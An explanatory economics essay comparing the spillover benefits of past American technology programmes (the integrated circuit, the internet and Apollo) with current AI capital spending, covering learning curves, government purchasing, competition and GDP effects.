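# Spillover benefits of past technology races compared with AI spending: the internet, integrated circuits and the space programme

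## What a spillover is, and how the programmes compare in size with AI spending

A spillover is a benefit of an investment that goes to people or firms who did not pay for it. Economists use the idea to explain why some technology programmes were worth far more than their sponsors earned from them. The standard American examples are the internet, the integrated circuit (many transistors on one piece of silicon) and the space programme of the 1960s. Defenders of today's spending on artificial intelligence often class it with these programmes. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 on capital investment, meaning long-lived assets, which here are mainly data centres, chips and power equipment. Governments paid for much of the earlier work, while a few companies are paying for most of the AI investment, which makes the comparison awkward.

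### Private and social returns

Suppose a firm spends $100 on a new process and gets back $110, while customers and other firms that didn't pay for the work gain another $60. The private return, which is the investor's gain per dollar spent, is 10%. The social return, which counts everyone's gains, is 70%. If the firm gets back only $90, it loses money and won't repeat the investment, even though the social return is still 50%. This gap between private and social returns is the usual reason economists give for public funding of research.

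The social return can also be lower than the private return. If 80 of the firm's 110 is business taken from rivals, the rivals lose that amount. Everyone together then gets 110 plus 60 minus 80, or 90, on an outlay of 100. The social return is minus 10%, although the investor still earns 10%. This could matter for AI, where several companies are racing to sell fairly similar models.

Investments can create spillovers through knowledge, prices and shared networks, and one investment may create large spillovers through one of these and small ones through another. Knowledge spillovers happen when other people learn what the investor learned, by reading a published paper, hiring away an engineer or taking a product apart. Lower prices also pass on gains. A buyer who would have paid $50 for something and gets it for $20 is $30 better off, which economists call consumer surplus. How much of this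 gain reaches buyers depends heavily on competition, since a monopolist can keep the price near $50. In a shared network such as a telephone system, each person who joins makes it more useful to everybody already on it, provided that no single owner can shut newcomers out. An AI company that sells cheap subscriptions and keeps its methods secret passes on gains through prices but very little through knowledge. A company that releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, passes on a good deal through both.

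Some inventions produce spillovers by most of these routes at once. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg called them general-purpose technologies and identified three features: people use them across most of the economy, they keep improving, and they prompt inventions in the sectors that use them. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples. A chip maker earns a few dollars from the hospital scanner its chip makes possible, so most of the value goes to others. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all three features. Adoption is high and growing, the core models are improving quickly, and companies are building coding assistants, search tools and new chips around them. The paper also reports that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and that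 the effect on productivity so far looks small.

The most important measure for that last point is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a factory produces 5% more with the same staff and machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 5%. Spillovers should eventually raise total factor productivity, because the people who receive them get more output without buying more input. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the White House's annual economic report, says that growth in rich countries comes mainly from this source because capital is already plentiful there.

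Crediting a spillover to a particular programme requires estimating what would have happened without the programme, or with a later start. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor came up with the integrated circuit within about a year of each other, so it would be silly to credit either company with all the later benefits of chips. Many programmes should probably be credited with making a technology available some years earlier, which can still be a large benefit.

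### Growth while the building goes on

Any sufficiently large project raises GDP while people are building it, whether or not the result is useful. For public projects, economists measure this effect with the fiscal multiplier, the change in output for each dollar of government spending. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a dollar spent on rockets raises output by $1.50, because the engineers spend their wages. A multiplier of 0.5 means that half the dollar's worth of work displaced other output. Large spending can encourage other investment (crowding in) or reduce it by taking people, money or materials that others would have used (crowding out).

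The building phase of AI has already added to US growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) traced AI through the national accounts for the first three quarters of that year and also found an outsized boost to demand. Furman thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth in other sectors might, very roughly, have made up half of the lost growth.

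Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy, to compare the data-centre boom with a scenario in which such spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would have been, and unemployment was about 0.1 percentage point lower.

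Imports explain almost all of the shortfall. Furman assumes that foreign suppliers provide three quarters of the extra investment (close to 90% for computers, about 10% for construction). An imported server adds the same amount to imports as to investment, so it leaves GDP unchanged. The economist Menzie Chinn reached a compatible result through simple accounting in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). In the third quarter, AI-related capital spending added about as much to GDP growth as AI-related imports subtracted.

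The stock market added about as much to GDP as the AI build-out did, because people whose shares have risen spend some of the gain. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute also sees this wealth effect behind recent consumer spending. Including the stock boom raises Furman's estimate to about 0.6% of GDP. The model may somewhat understate the effects. Furman warns in *What If?* that it tends to show small responses, partly because economies do absorb shocks and partly because its parameters come from calm decades.

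Neither the 0.3% nor the 0.6% includes any benefit from using AI. Furman deliberately leaves out productivity gains, and calls the signs of them so far "debatable and not large". Productivity gains can raise output permanently, while the boost from AI investment ends when the building stops. The White House economists confuse the two when they compare forecasts of how much AI will eventually raise GDP, which start at about 1% over ten years, with the 1.3% at an annual rate that AI investment added in the first half of 2025. They describe the investment figure as "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates", but it can't, because those forecasts are about productivity.

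There are also signs of crowding out. By Furman's figures, private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, non-residential construction excluding data centres and power fell 13% after adjusting for costs. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes the crowding out more to competition for real resources than to interest rates. Builders in parts of the country cannot find workers, and computer prices, which used to fall, rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter. Baker also points to the deportation of many workers, so AI is not the only likely cause. Power construction rose 6%, some of it probably to serve data centres, which would be modest crowding in.

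### Who paid, for what, and how much

The space programme was a government project. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, in open rivalry with the Soviet Union, and Congress funded it. NASA paid most of the money to private contractors and landed the first crew in 1969. Its spending peaked in the mid-1960s at over 0.7% of GDP, and in 1966 it made up 4.4% of the federal budget.

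Two private companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented the integrated circuit. The government became a customer because it wanted small, light and reliable electronics for the Minuteman missile and the Apollo guidance computer. By the economist John Tilton's count, government demand accounted for all American output of integrated circuits in 1962, worth about $4 million. In 1968 it still accounted for more than a third of a market that had grown to over $300 million.

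Public money for the internet came in two main stages. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for the ARPANET, which from 1969 let researchers at different sites use one another's computers. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation began building a larger network, NSFNET, to connect universities, and in 1995 it handed the traffic over to commercial carriers. NSFNET cost the foundation about $200 million. Total public spending on the early internet was higher, since this figure leaves out the ARPANET and whatever universities spent on their own equipment.

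The best figures for AI spending are those the companies gave investors with their October 2026 results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the guidance for the year: $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Alphabet, about $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, and takes the top of each range to reach $828 billion. *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, relays a *Financial Times* count of $1.1 trillion for the first four companies from 2023 to June 2026. Fitzgerald's third-quarter total adds $210 billion.

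| Programme | Total cost | Yearly peak | Share of US GDP at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | About $26 billion for Apollo alone, 1960–73 | About $5.9 billion for the whole agency, 1966 | Over 0.7% |
| Government purchases of integrated circuits | About $400 million, 1962–68 | About $115 million, 1968 | About 0.01% |
| NSFNET | About $200 million, 1986–95 | Some $20 million in an average year | Under 0.001% |
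| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | About $1.3 trillion, 2023 to September 2026 | $720–740 billion, 2026 | About 2.2% |
| The same four and SpaceX | No comparable total | Up to $828 billion, 2026 | About 2.5% |

The dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation, so the last column is the one to compare. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) gives a lower figure for the Moon programme, about 0.4% of GDP a year, because Apollo took only around half of NASA's budget. The paper puts the equivalent today at $100 billion a year. The four companies spent twice that amount in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

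The AI rows overstate AI spending. Totals for 2026 differ by hundreds of billions of dollars depending on when they were compiled and which companies they include, and none covers only AI. Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Its cloud division accounted for about two thirds of the company's capital spending in the third quarter. Meta's figure includes payments on finance leases (Meta, 2026), which not every company counts in the same way. The companies also build abroad, so the percentages compare their spending with American GDP but are not shares of it.

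Furman's figure of 1.3% of GDP above trend is probably a better measure of what the AI boom has added in the United States, and even that is nearly twice NASA's peak share. Total American spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment is about 2½% of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. That share is already higher than the telecoms and fibre boom of the late 1990s reached, and close to the 2.6% that White House economists give for railway investment in 1854.

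The two programmes in the table with the best reputations, government chip purchases and NSFNET, cost the public a negligible share of GDP. If their benefits were enormous, the amount spent had almost nothing to do with it, and the size of AI spending is no evidence of large spillovers either.

### The argument from past programmes

The White House economists compare AI to the Industrial Revolution and the scale of AI investment to that of the railways. They also cite an estimate that the information-technology revolution raised American GDP by about 14%. Chessen, a technology policy fellow at RAND, and Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, argue from the space programme. They credit Apollo with technological spin-offs, the beginnings of a commercial launch industry and scholarships that brought thousands of students into science and engineering. A contributor to the IMF's magazine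 (2026) leaves open whether AI is a short-lived bubble or a productivity boom like that of the 1990s.

In its strongest form, the argument is that the people who build a general-purpose technology can collect only a fraction of what it is worth. The rest goes to users and to inventors in other industries, often in ways that nobody planned, as when online shopping grew out of a network that engineers began in 1969 by linking a few research computers. Sponsors' accounts therefore understate the value of such programmes, and the early internet's revenue was a very poor guide to its worth. AI has the same features, and Carollo and colleagues think that it already speeds up research itself. So society can come out ahead even if shareholders lose much of their money, and a year's delay loses a year of benefits that appear in no company's accounts. The argument does not depend on Amazon making a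 profit or on any of the 0.6% in Furman's simulation.

The argument that AI spending will produce similar spillovers depends on the benefits reaching people other than the owners, who are trying to keep them. NASA had nothing to sell, but Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, describes the spending to shareholders as a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and expects the cloud division to become a trillion-dollar business within five to ten years. Customers may still gain a great deal, but only to the extent that competitors hold prices down or knowledge leaks out. The argument also relies on three famous successes that people picked after the fact.

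Chessen and Martell's argument does not fully support the companies' current budgets, because they think private money leans too heavily towards generative AI. They use Apollo to argue for a federal programme that would pay for what the companies leave undone: other technical approaches, safety research and help for small businesses that want to use AI.

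## Integrated circuits: how an early buyer brought the price down

The American government spent little on integrated circuits, or chips, so the case for a large spillover depends on when it bought them. It ordered chips in volume while they were too expensive for almost everyone else. As the makers got better at producing them, the price fell until computer companies wanted them too. Those later customers got cheap chips without having paid the high early prices.

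### Why missiles and spacecraft came first

At first, chips were a bad buy for most purposes. A chip could cost 50 times as much as the separate transistors, resistors and capacitors that did the same job, according to the historian Leslie Berlin, cited in Andrew Butrica's chapter of NASA's *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight* (2016). Around the end of 1961, Texas Instruments cut its price from $435 to $76 in 90 days but saw little extra demand. IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker in 1960, yet it decided against using chips in its new 360 series of computers, according to Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988). Many circuit designers also disliked chips because ready-made circuits threatened their jobs.

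Designers of missiles and spacecraft weighed the cost differently. By one estimate, each pound they took off a missile saved 100 pounds of fuel. Reliability was also a serious problem. A 1952 study found that faulty vacuum tubes kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working properly. Transistors were sturdier than tubes, but workers still had to solder each one into its circuit by hand, and the number of joints kept growing. *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command booklet from about 1965, records a twelvefold rise in active electronic components between the B-17 bomber of the Second World War and the B-58. A chip replaces many of those joints with connections made during manufacture. This was worth far more than $50 in a computer that had to steer a spacecraft to the Moon.

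### The learning curve

Makers mostly learned how to raise the yield, the share of circuits on each silicon wafer that work. According to figures NASA's managers used in the 1960s, 25% of the circuits on a finished wafer were useless and handling ruined another 25%. Of the rest, 25% of the original total were good enough only for low-quality commercial products, 15% for industrial or military products, and 10% for aerospace. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its circuits work, so doubling the yield roughly halves the cost of each good circuit.

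Fairchild's process included a long spell in a very hot furnace that damaged the silicon. Ed Porter, a technician still studying for his engineering degree, suggested using epitaxy instead, which meant growing a special silicon layer on the wafer. Yields rose more than 25-fold, according to Laws (2019), *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*. Fairchild was struggling to fill its Apollo orders at the time, which gave it a strong reason to try the method. But Bell Labs had developed epitaxy for transistors, so the chip orders explain only part of the improvement.

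Economists summarise this kind of progress with a learning curve, the fall in unit cost as cumulative production grows. The usual formula is

c(Q) = c₁ × Q⁻ᵇ

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is the number of units made so far and b measures how steep the curve is. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. If b is 0.32, that factor is 0.8, and cost falls by 20% per doubling. For memory chips in the 1970s, Slomovic reproduces a steeper curve, on which the price per bit fell to 68% of its previous level with each doubling. That corresponds to a b of about 0.56.

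Suppose that a unit is a batch of 1,000 circuits and that the circuits in the first batch cost $100 each.

| Doublings | Circuits made so far | Cost if each doubling saves 20% | Cost if each doubling saves 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $80 | $68 |
| 2 | 4,000 | $64 | $46 |
| 3 | 8,000 | $51 | $31 |
| 5 | 32,000 | $33 | $15 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | $11 | $2 |

The first ten doublings of output take about a million circuits and the eleventh takes another million, so an early order can matter much more than a late one. If the industry has made 100,000 circuits, an order for 200,000 more triples its total output and cuts the cost per circuit by about 30% on the gentler curve. After 240 million circuits, the same order cuts it by about 0.03%.

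### What the government bought, year by year

The best yearly figures are from Tilton (1971), whose shipments and government shares Slomovic reprints. The last column gives the rough number of circuits, calculated by dividing the value of each year's shipments by Tilton's average price.

| Year | US shipments | Government purchases | Government share | Average price | Circuits sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
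| 1962 | $4m | $4m | 100% | $50.00 | 0.08m |
| 1963 | $16m | $15m | 94% | $31.60 | 0.5m |
| 1964 | $41m | $35m | 85% | $18.50 | 2.2m |
| 1965 | $79m | $57m | 72% | $8.33 | 9.5m |
| 1966 | $148m | $78m | 53% | $5.05 | 29m |
| 1967 | $228m | $98m | 43% | $3.32 | 69m |
| 1968 | $312m | $115m | 37% | $2.33 | 134m |

The average price of an integrated circuit fell by 95% in six years while cumulative sales rose from about 80,000 to about 244 million, or between 11 and 12 doublings. That is a 23% fall in price per doubling. This estimate is crude, partly because prices include profit margins and partly because some of the fall came from work on transistors that would have gone ahead anyway. The chips also improved, so the price of a given amount of computing fell faster than the price of a chip.

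Government buying never shrank during these years, but its share fell because private purchases grew faster, from about $1 million in 1963 to $22 million in 1965 and $197 million in 1968. Private buyers overtook the government in 1967.

Tilton's figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates, and others disagree, but his look much more reliable. Jerome Kraus, in a 1973 thesis, put shipments in 1963 at 4.5 million circuits, nine times as many as the table implies. That would make the average price about $3.60, yet the Apollo programme, which bought in bulk, paid $15 each for 3,000 Fairchild circuits in April 1963. Berlin describes an order for 500,000 circuits, placed within a year of the spring of 1964, as 20% of the industry's output in the previous year. That would put output at 2.5 million, close to the table's 2.2 million for 1964.

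### Did Apollo take 60% of the chips?

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the Apollo Guidance Computer, which steered the spacecraft, around Fairchild's circuits. A popular claim is that it used about 60% of all chips made at the time. Laws gives this figure as Apollo's share of American production during 1963. According to a NASA web page, MIT had used some 60% of the world's available chips by 1963.

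The number of circuits Apollo bought makes both versions hard to believe. The first model of the computer, called Block I, needed 4,100 chips. Laws reports that the programme bought nearly 200,000 for Block I, enough for about 48 computers, and an *Aviation Week* article of November 1964 gave the same total for the whole of Apollo to that date. But 60% of the half a million circuits sold in 1963 would be 300,000. Even if all 200,000 had arrived in 1963, Apollo's share would have been only 40%, and some arrived in other years. The result is similar by value. At the $20–30 each that Laws reports, the 200,000 chips cost $4–6 million, against total shipments of $16 million in 1963.

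The claim could be closer to the truth for 1962. The industry sold perhaps 80,000 circuits that year, and 60% of them would have filled about a dozen computers. MIT's engineers also used up chips in testing, but they did not finish their first chip-based prototype until early 1963, so a 60% share is possible but seems unlikely.

Eldon Hall, who led the computer's hardware design, later wrote that NASA bought more than a million circuits for Apollo between 1962 and 1967. Butrica wondered how the total could have reached a million when sources from 1964 and 1965 give figures of 150,000 or 200,000. The likely explanation, from Laws, is that the second model, Block II, used another 800,000. The Block II computers that flew held fewer than 80,000 circuits in total, so most of the 800,000 went into ground testing, spares or computers that stayed on Earth. MIT released the Block II design for production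 in July 1965, and the industry sold over nine million circuits that year. The industry therefore learned far less from making these 800,000 circuits than from making the first 200,000.

The other famous customer was the Air Force, which announced in December 1962 that its Minuteman II missile would use chips. Each missile needed about 3,000, and by 1965 factories were making six or seven missiles a week. NASA's history repeats an estimate that this took more than 4,000 circuits a week, but six missiles at 3,000 each would take 18,000. The lower figure is about 200,000 a year, as many as Apollo had bought in total by late 1964, while the higher one is about a million, or a tenth of all the chips sold in 1965.

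Apollo was probably the largest single customer for integrated circuits from 1962 to 1964, and Minuteman II took over in 1965. The Computer History Museum's timeline page *1962* gives the same order, but its exhibit *ICs Rocket to Success* has Apollo in the lead through 1965. Official statistics cannot show which was larger, because the Commerce Department counted NASA and the armed forces together as "defense", and chip makers often did not know where their products ended up.

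The two programmes may also have accounted for less of the early demand than their fame suggests. Apollo's $4–6 million was only about a tenth of the $54 million that the government spent on chips between 1962 and 1964. Much of the rest presumably went into airborne computers, radar equipment and other lesser-known military systems.

### Would the industry have grown anyway?

Private companies invented the chip without a government programme. Jack Kilby built his first circuits at Texas Instruments without public funding, though he knew the military was interested, and Fairchild developed Noyce's version itself. The armed services were backing other ideas. The Navy spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which stacked components in modules around a vacuum tube, and the Army put $26 million into Micromodule, a transistor version. The transistor made Tinkertoy obsolete, and the chip did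 the same to Micromodule. The Air Force favoured "molecular electronics", in which a block of material would work as a circuit without separate parts. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study which concluded that defence projects had directly produced almost none of the major semiconductor innovations.

The government did much more once the chip existed. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to design and make circuits, and largely paid for the company's first chip factory in 1961, according to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*. Military buyers gave young firms cash through progress payments and told makers in detail what was going wrong. They also wanted a second supplier for important parts. This second-sourcing pushed companies to share designs and know-how with rivals, which spread knowledge as well as lowering prices.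 When MIT asked five other firms to supply Apollo's circuit, only one, Transitron, delivered on time. The others learned how hard the new process was, which must have been useful to them later.

In the booklet's foreword, Air Force General Bernard Schriever attributed the chip's origin and growth to wise Defense Department policy, active management by the Air Force and a "spirited response by industry". His account is weak evidence because he ran the command responsible for that management.

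Berlin and another historian, Christophe Lécuyer, date the commercial turning point to the spring of 1964 and credit Fairchild's decision to sell some of its circuits for less than the equivalent separate components, and for less than they cost to make. Fairchild was betting that higher volume would bring its costs down, as had happened with transistors. One Fairchild transistor had sold for $150 in February 1958, $28.50 in September 1959 and under 10 cents by the mid-1960s. The bet worked. The order for 500,000 circuits came within a year, and in 1966 the computer maker Burroughs ordered 20 million, about 20 times as many as Apollo bought in total. In November 1965, Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) quoted a price of 99 cents for a Fairchild chip with two logic gates.

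This shows that private firms could go down the learning curve at their own expense. But Fairchild made its bet after the government had bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and after epitaxy had greatly improved its yields. Herbert Kleiman, who wrote a dissertation on the industry in 1966, thought it highly unlikely that the company could have launched its commercial line without NASA's purchases of its more expensive circuits. He also believed that NASA's choice reassured engineers who were hesitant about the new technology, but admitted that nobody could measure this.

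Private customers bought only about $7 million worth of chips up to the end of 1964. Without the government, some company would have had to sell far more of them at a loss, for years, while hoping that costs kept falling. Texas Instruments or Fairchild might have done this more slowly. Transistors were improving anyway and much of that progress carried over to chips, so a delay of a few years seems much more plausible than no chip industry at all. That delay would also have held back computers and everything that depends on them.

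Britain is a rough comparison. Geoffrey Dummer of the Royal Radar Establishment publicly described the idea of an integrated circuit in 1952, and a contractor had built a model by 1957. The British government would not pay for further development, and the work stopped. Within a decade of the first American orders, chip makers no longer needed a government to be the first buyer. Intel's 1971 microprocessor, for example, grew out of an order from a Japanese calculator company.

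### How much chip makers learned from one another

Learning creates a spillover between producers only if one firm's experience lowers another firm's costs. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured this in a 1994 paper, using quarterly data on the makers of seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one. Firms learned as much from a chip made by a foreign firm as from one made by another firm in their own country, but very little of the learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next.

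Although a firm learns only a third as much from a rival's chip as from its own, the spillover is large in an industry with many firms. Suppose ten firms have each made 10 million chips. Each has 10 million units of its own experience and gains the equivalent of 30 million from the other nine, so three quarters of its total comes from rivals. With three equal firms the share from rivals falls to 40%, and with a single producer it is zero. The finding that firms learn as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones also means that American purchases could lower costs in Japan, a spillover benefit for the world but not the Air Force's reason for buying chips.

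These estimates concern memory chips made a decade or more after Apollo. If anything, knowledge probably spread between companies faster in the early 1960s. By 1963, thirty companies were using Fairchild's manufacturing process, and some Fairchild engineers had left to start Signetics and to build up Amelco, a new chip subsidiary of Teledyne.

### Do AI orders make chips cheaper for everyone else?

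The companies building AI data centres are, like the Air Force, impatient customers who will pay a lot for performance. The important difference is that they compete for factory space with the makers of phones, cars and ordinary computers. In 1963 private customers bought about $1 million worth of chips, so the government had almost no other buyers to displace.

The conflict is clearest in memory chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked chips that sit next to the processor. Micron, one of the main producers, has told investors that it takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as standard memory. Each bit of it therefore uses wafer area that could have yielded about three bits for laptops and phones. In December 2025 Micron said that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand, to serve its larger customers better. The market research firm TrendForce forecast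 in January 2026 that contract prices for conventional memory would rise by 55–60% in one quarter. On the Irwin and Klenow estimate, a producer must double its cumulative output to cut costs by 20%, so learning cannot come close to offsetting such a rise in the short run.

Baker noted that computer prices rose at an annualised rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that higher prices have reached finished machines. Tariffs and other factors may have contributed, and the figure does not isolate the effect of AI. But the story about Apollo would lead one to expect falling prices.

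New factories should eventually relieve the shortage. Memory makers have often responded to high prices by building too much, and a glut would help other buyers. Probably the best argument for a chip spillover from AI is that AI orders could pay for the early, expensive stage of each new manufacturing process, which phone makers would then use at lower cost. Little learning carries over between generations, so each new one starts with high costs, and a large early order can still lower them by doubling cumulative output several times. The AI chips themselves may offer less to later buyers, because they go out of date within a few years.

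Whether lower costs become lower prices depends on competition, and there is far less of it than in the 1960s. According to American Affairs, around the start of 2025 only Taiwan's TSMC had a firm hold on making the most advanced processors, while Samsung was struggling with the latest process and Intel was behind. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were the only established makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. All of these companies need lithography machines from one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, to make their most advanced chips. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta now design some of their own chips, which puts pressure on Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors. But these four companies have no advanced factories, so they mostly compete for the same capacity at TSMC.

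Suppliers in that position can keep much of the gain. Reuters reported that TSMC cancelled a 40% discount for Intel after Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, made disparaging remarks about relying on Taiwan. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the financial year that ended in January 2025, so it sold its products for roughly four times what they cost to produce. In 1964, by contrast, Fairchild was selling below cost to win customers.

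It is also much harder for newcomers to enter the market now. When orders from computer makers filled the chip factories in the mid-1960s, the established suppliers lost interest in Apollo's small and demanding business. Philco, which Ford had bought, took a licence from Fairchild, set up a production line in Pennsylvania and made most of the Block II circuits at a lower price than anyone else had quoted. In 1988, according to Slomovic, a first-rate memory factory cost about $200 million. One of ASML's most advanced machines now sells for $250–400 million. The most likely new competitors are Chinese memory makers, which in early 2025 were still selling mainly to China's own electronics industry. If high prices bring them into the wider market, AI companies will have helped to pay for the competition that eventually makes memory cheap again. Few of them would have planned this, and Washington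 would probably try to prevent it.

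## The internet: how open research and shared standards spread

The public money behind the internet mostly paid for research on a technology that did not yet exist, whereas government orders helped the chip industry by creating demand for an existing product. The internet researchers shared what they learned, so universities and companies could copy the technology for little more than the cost of writing the software. Today's leading AI companies share much less, although a good deal of what they know gets out anyway.

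### From packet switching to TCP/IP

A telephone call in the 1960s kept a line open throughout. Computers send data in short bursts, so a line held open between two of them would sit idle most of the time. Packet switching instead breaks each message into small packets that carry their destination address and travel separately, so many users can share one line and traffic can go round a broken link. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed such a network while studying how communications could survive a nuclear attack. Donald Davies and Roger Scantlebury did similar work at Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

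Both groups made their ideas public. At a 1967 conference, Scantlebury presented the British work and cited Baran's, and Lawrence Roberts of ARPA presented an early design for the ARPANET. IBM and Control Data chose not to bid for the contract to build the network, and some Bell Laboratories engineers insisted that packet switching wouldn't work. ARPA hired Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm in Massachusetts. In the 1970s, ARPA let BBN spin off a commercial packet-switching service, Telenet, which eventually became part of Sprint's data network.

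By 1973 ARPA was also paying for packet networks that ran over radio and satellite links. Their speeds and error rates differed from those of telephone lines, so engineers couldn't connect the networks directly. Robert Kahn of ARPA and Vinton Cerf of Stanford designed a common set of rules, TCP/IP, that lets separate networks exchange packets. IP puts the addresses on each packet, while TCP detects missing packets and resends them. Cerf's team published a detailed specification in December 1974, according to Defense Media Network. Groups at Stanford, BBN and University College London then turned it into working software under ARPA contracts.

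Engineers discussed and specified the rules in open documents called requests for comments, which the internet's standards body still uses. An ARPA-funded group at Berkeley built TCP/IP into its own version of Unix, an operating system from Bell Laboratories. Researchers took up the Berkeley version quickly because it came with its source code, which they could read and change. It also ran on machines from Sun Microsystems, a new company with several founders from the Berkeley group. Xerox paid for Ethernet, which connects computers within a building, and ARPA paid a group at MIT to write TCP software for Xerox's small computers and later for the IBM PC.

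The ARPANET itself was much less open, because ARPA restricted who could use it. People who were shut out built their own networks, including CSNET for computer science departments and BITNET for universities. In 1983 the internet had only about 200 computers, according to *Computer Networking* (1995).

### NSFNET and the handover

In 1985 ARPA handed part of the network to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which wanted researchers across the country to have access to its supercomputers. The NSF paid for the backbone, the main long-distance lines, but gave universities little help with their own equipment, so they bought it themselves and could choose their suppliers. By the early 1990s an industry was making routers, the machines that direct packets. IBM and MCI also put millions of dollars into the backbone. The NSF switched to a routing method that allowed several backbones to work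 side by side, which commercial carriers would later need.

The NSF's rules kept commercial traffic off its network. Firms such as Proteon already sold networking products, but nobody sold internet service until 1989, as Cerf recalls in Defense Media Network's *A DARPA Perspective on the Development of the Internet*. The first two commercial carriers, PSINet and UUNET, entered the market that year. By 1994 there were at least three dozen providers, according to the National Research Council's *Realizing the Information Future* (1994). Stephen Wolff, who ran NSFNET, saw no technical reason for the government to remain the sole operator and planned the handover, which was completed in 1995. By then over five million computers were permanently connected to the internet.

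Private investment grew quickly after that because entry was cheap. Shane Greenstein (2001) explains in *Commercialization of the Internet* that a university's dial-up service already contained nearly everything an internet provider needed. An entrepreneur had to add little more than a billing system, and a bachelor's degree in computer science or electrical engineering was more than enough training. Thousands of small providers opened, and by 1997 industry revenue was between $3 billion and $5 billion. Companies also spent heavily on fibre-optic cable, though much of that spending came too early to benefit investors. Internet access brought in $39 billion in 2006, when 73% of American households were online.

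Greenstein also thinks the NSF was lucky to open the network to business just as the World Wide Web gave ordinary people a reason to want it. The NSF's managers had not foreseen this demand, partly because their rules had kept most potential customers from trying the network.

### Collective invention

In *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations* (2011), Greenstein classes the internet as "collective invention", the economic historian Robert Allen's idea of many people improving a technology and regularly sharing their results. He argues that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo programme are poor models for how the internet developed. Each was an urgent project to build a particular thing, whereas the internet had no single inventor and no customer who had asked for it.

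ARPA's officials often picked strong researchers, gave them a lot of money and left the details to them. In return, the researchers had to attempt ambitious work, document it and share it with one another. They also used the network every day, so they soon learned which ideas were useful, and local administrators didn't install the bad ones. More than fifty people made important contributions to the standard design of email in the 1970s and 1980s. Kahn later said that ARPA "would never have funded a computer network in order to facilitate e-mail", because telephones seemed good enough.

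The internet is a weak precedent for a large AI programme with a fixed goal, such as the one Chessen and Martell want to model on Apollo. It also gives little support to people who cite it as successful industrial policy. Langlois (2015), in *The Internet as Collective Invention*, a review of a later book by Greenstein, calls the process "very much a spontaneous" one, with many uncoordinated government influences. But the government paid for most of the early research and was its first customer. ARPA enforced the sharing, and the NSF's managers worked for years to make the handover possible. So the process was spontaneous mainly in that nobody in Washington chose the result.

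American research agencies do not deserve credit for everything people now do online, because private firms and European scientists also did a good deal of the work. Bell Laboratories created Unix, Xerox developed Ethernet, and the telephone companies had already built the lines. TCP/IP drew on the designs of the French engineer Louis Pouzin as well as the British work on packets. Tim Berners-Lee, a British scientist, invented the Web at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which in 1993 released the software for anyone to use.

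Computer networks would have existed without ARPA. Hundreds of thousands of IBM employees used the company's internal network in the mid-1980s, and IBM's proprietary networking business brought in several billion dollars a year by the end of the decade. The National Research Council thinks this kind of success limited such companies' interest in the internet. It is less certain that a network nobody owned would have appeared. A company that controls a standard can gain by keeping customers locked in, as Greenstein says IBM did when it kept its outdated code for representing text on mainframes. Without ARPA and the NSF, people might have had email at about the same time, but new businesses might have had to build on a much more expensive and divided network.

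### What the public paid

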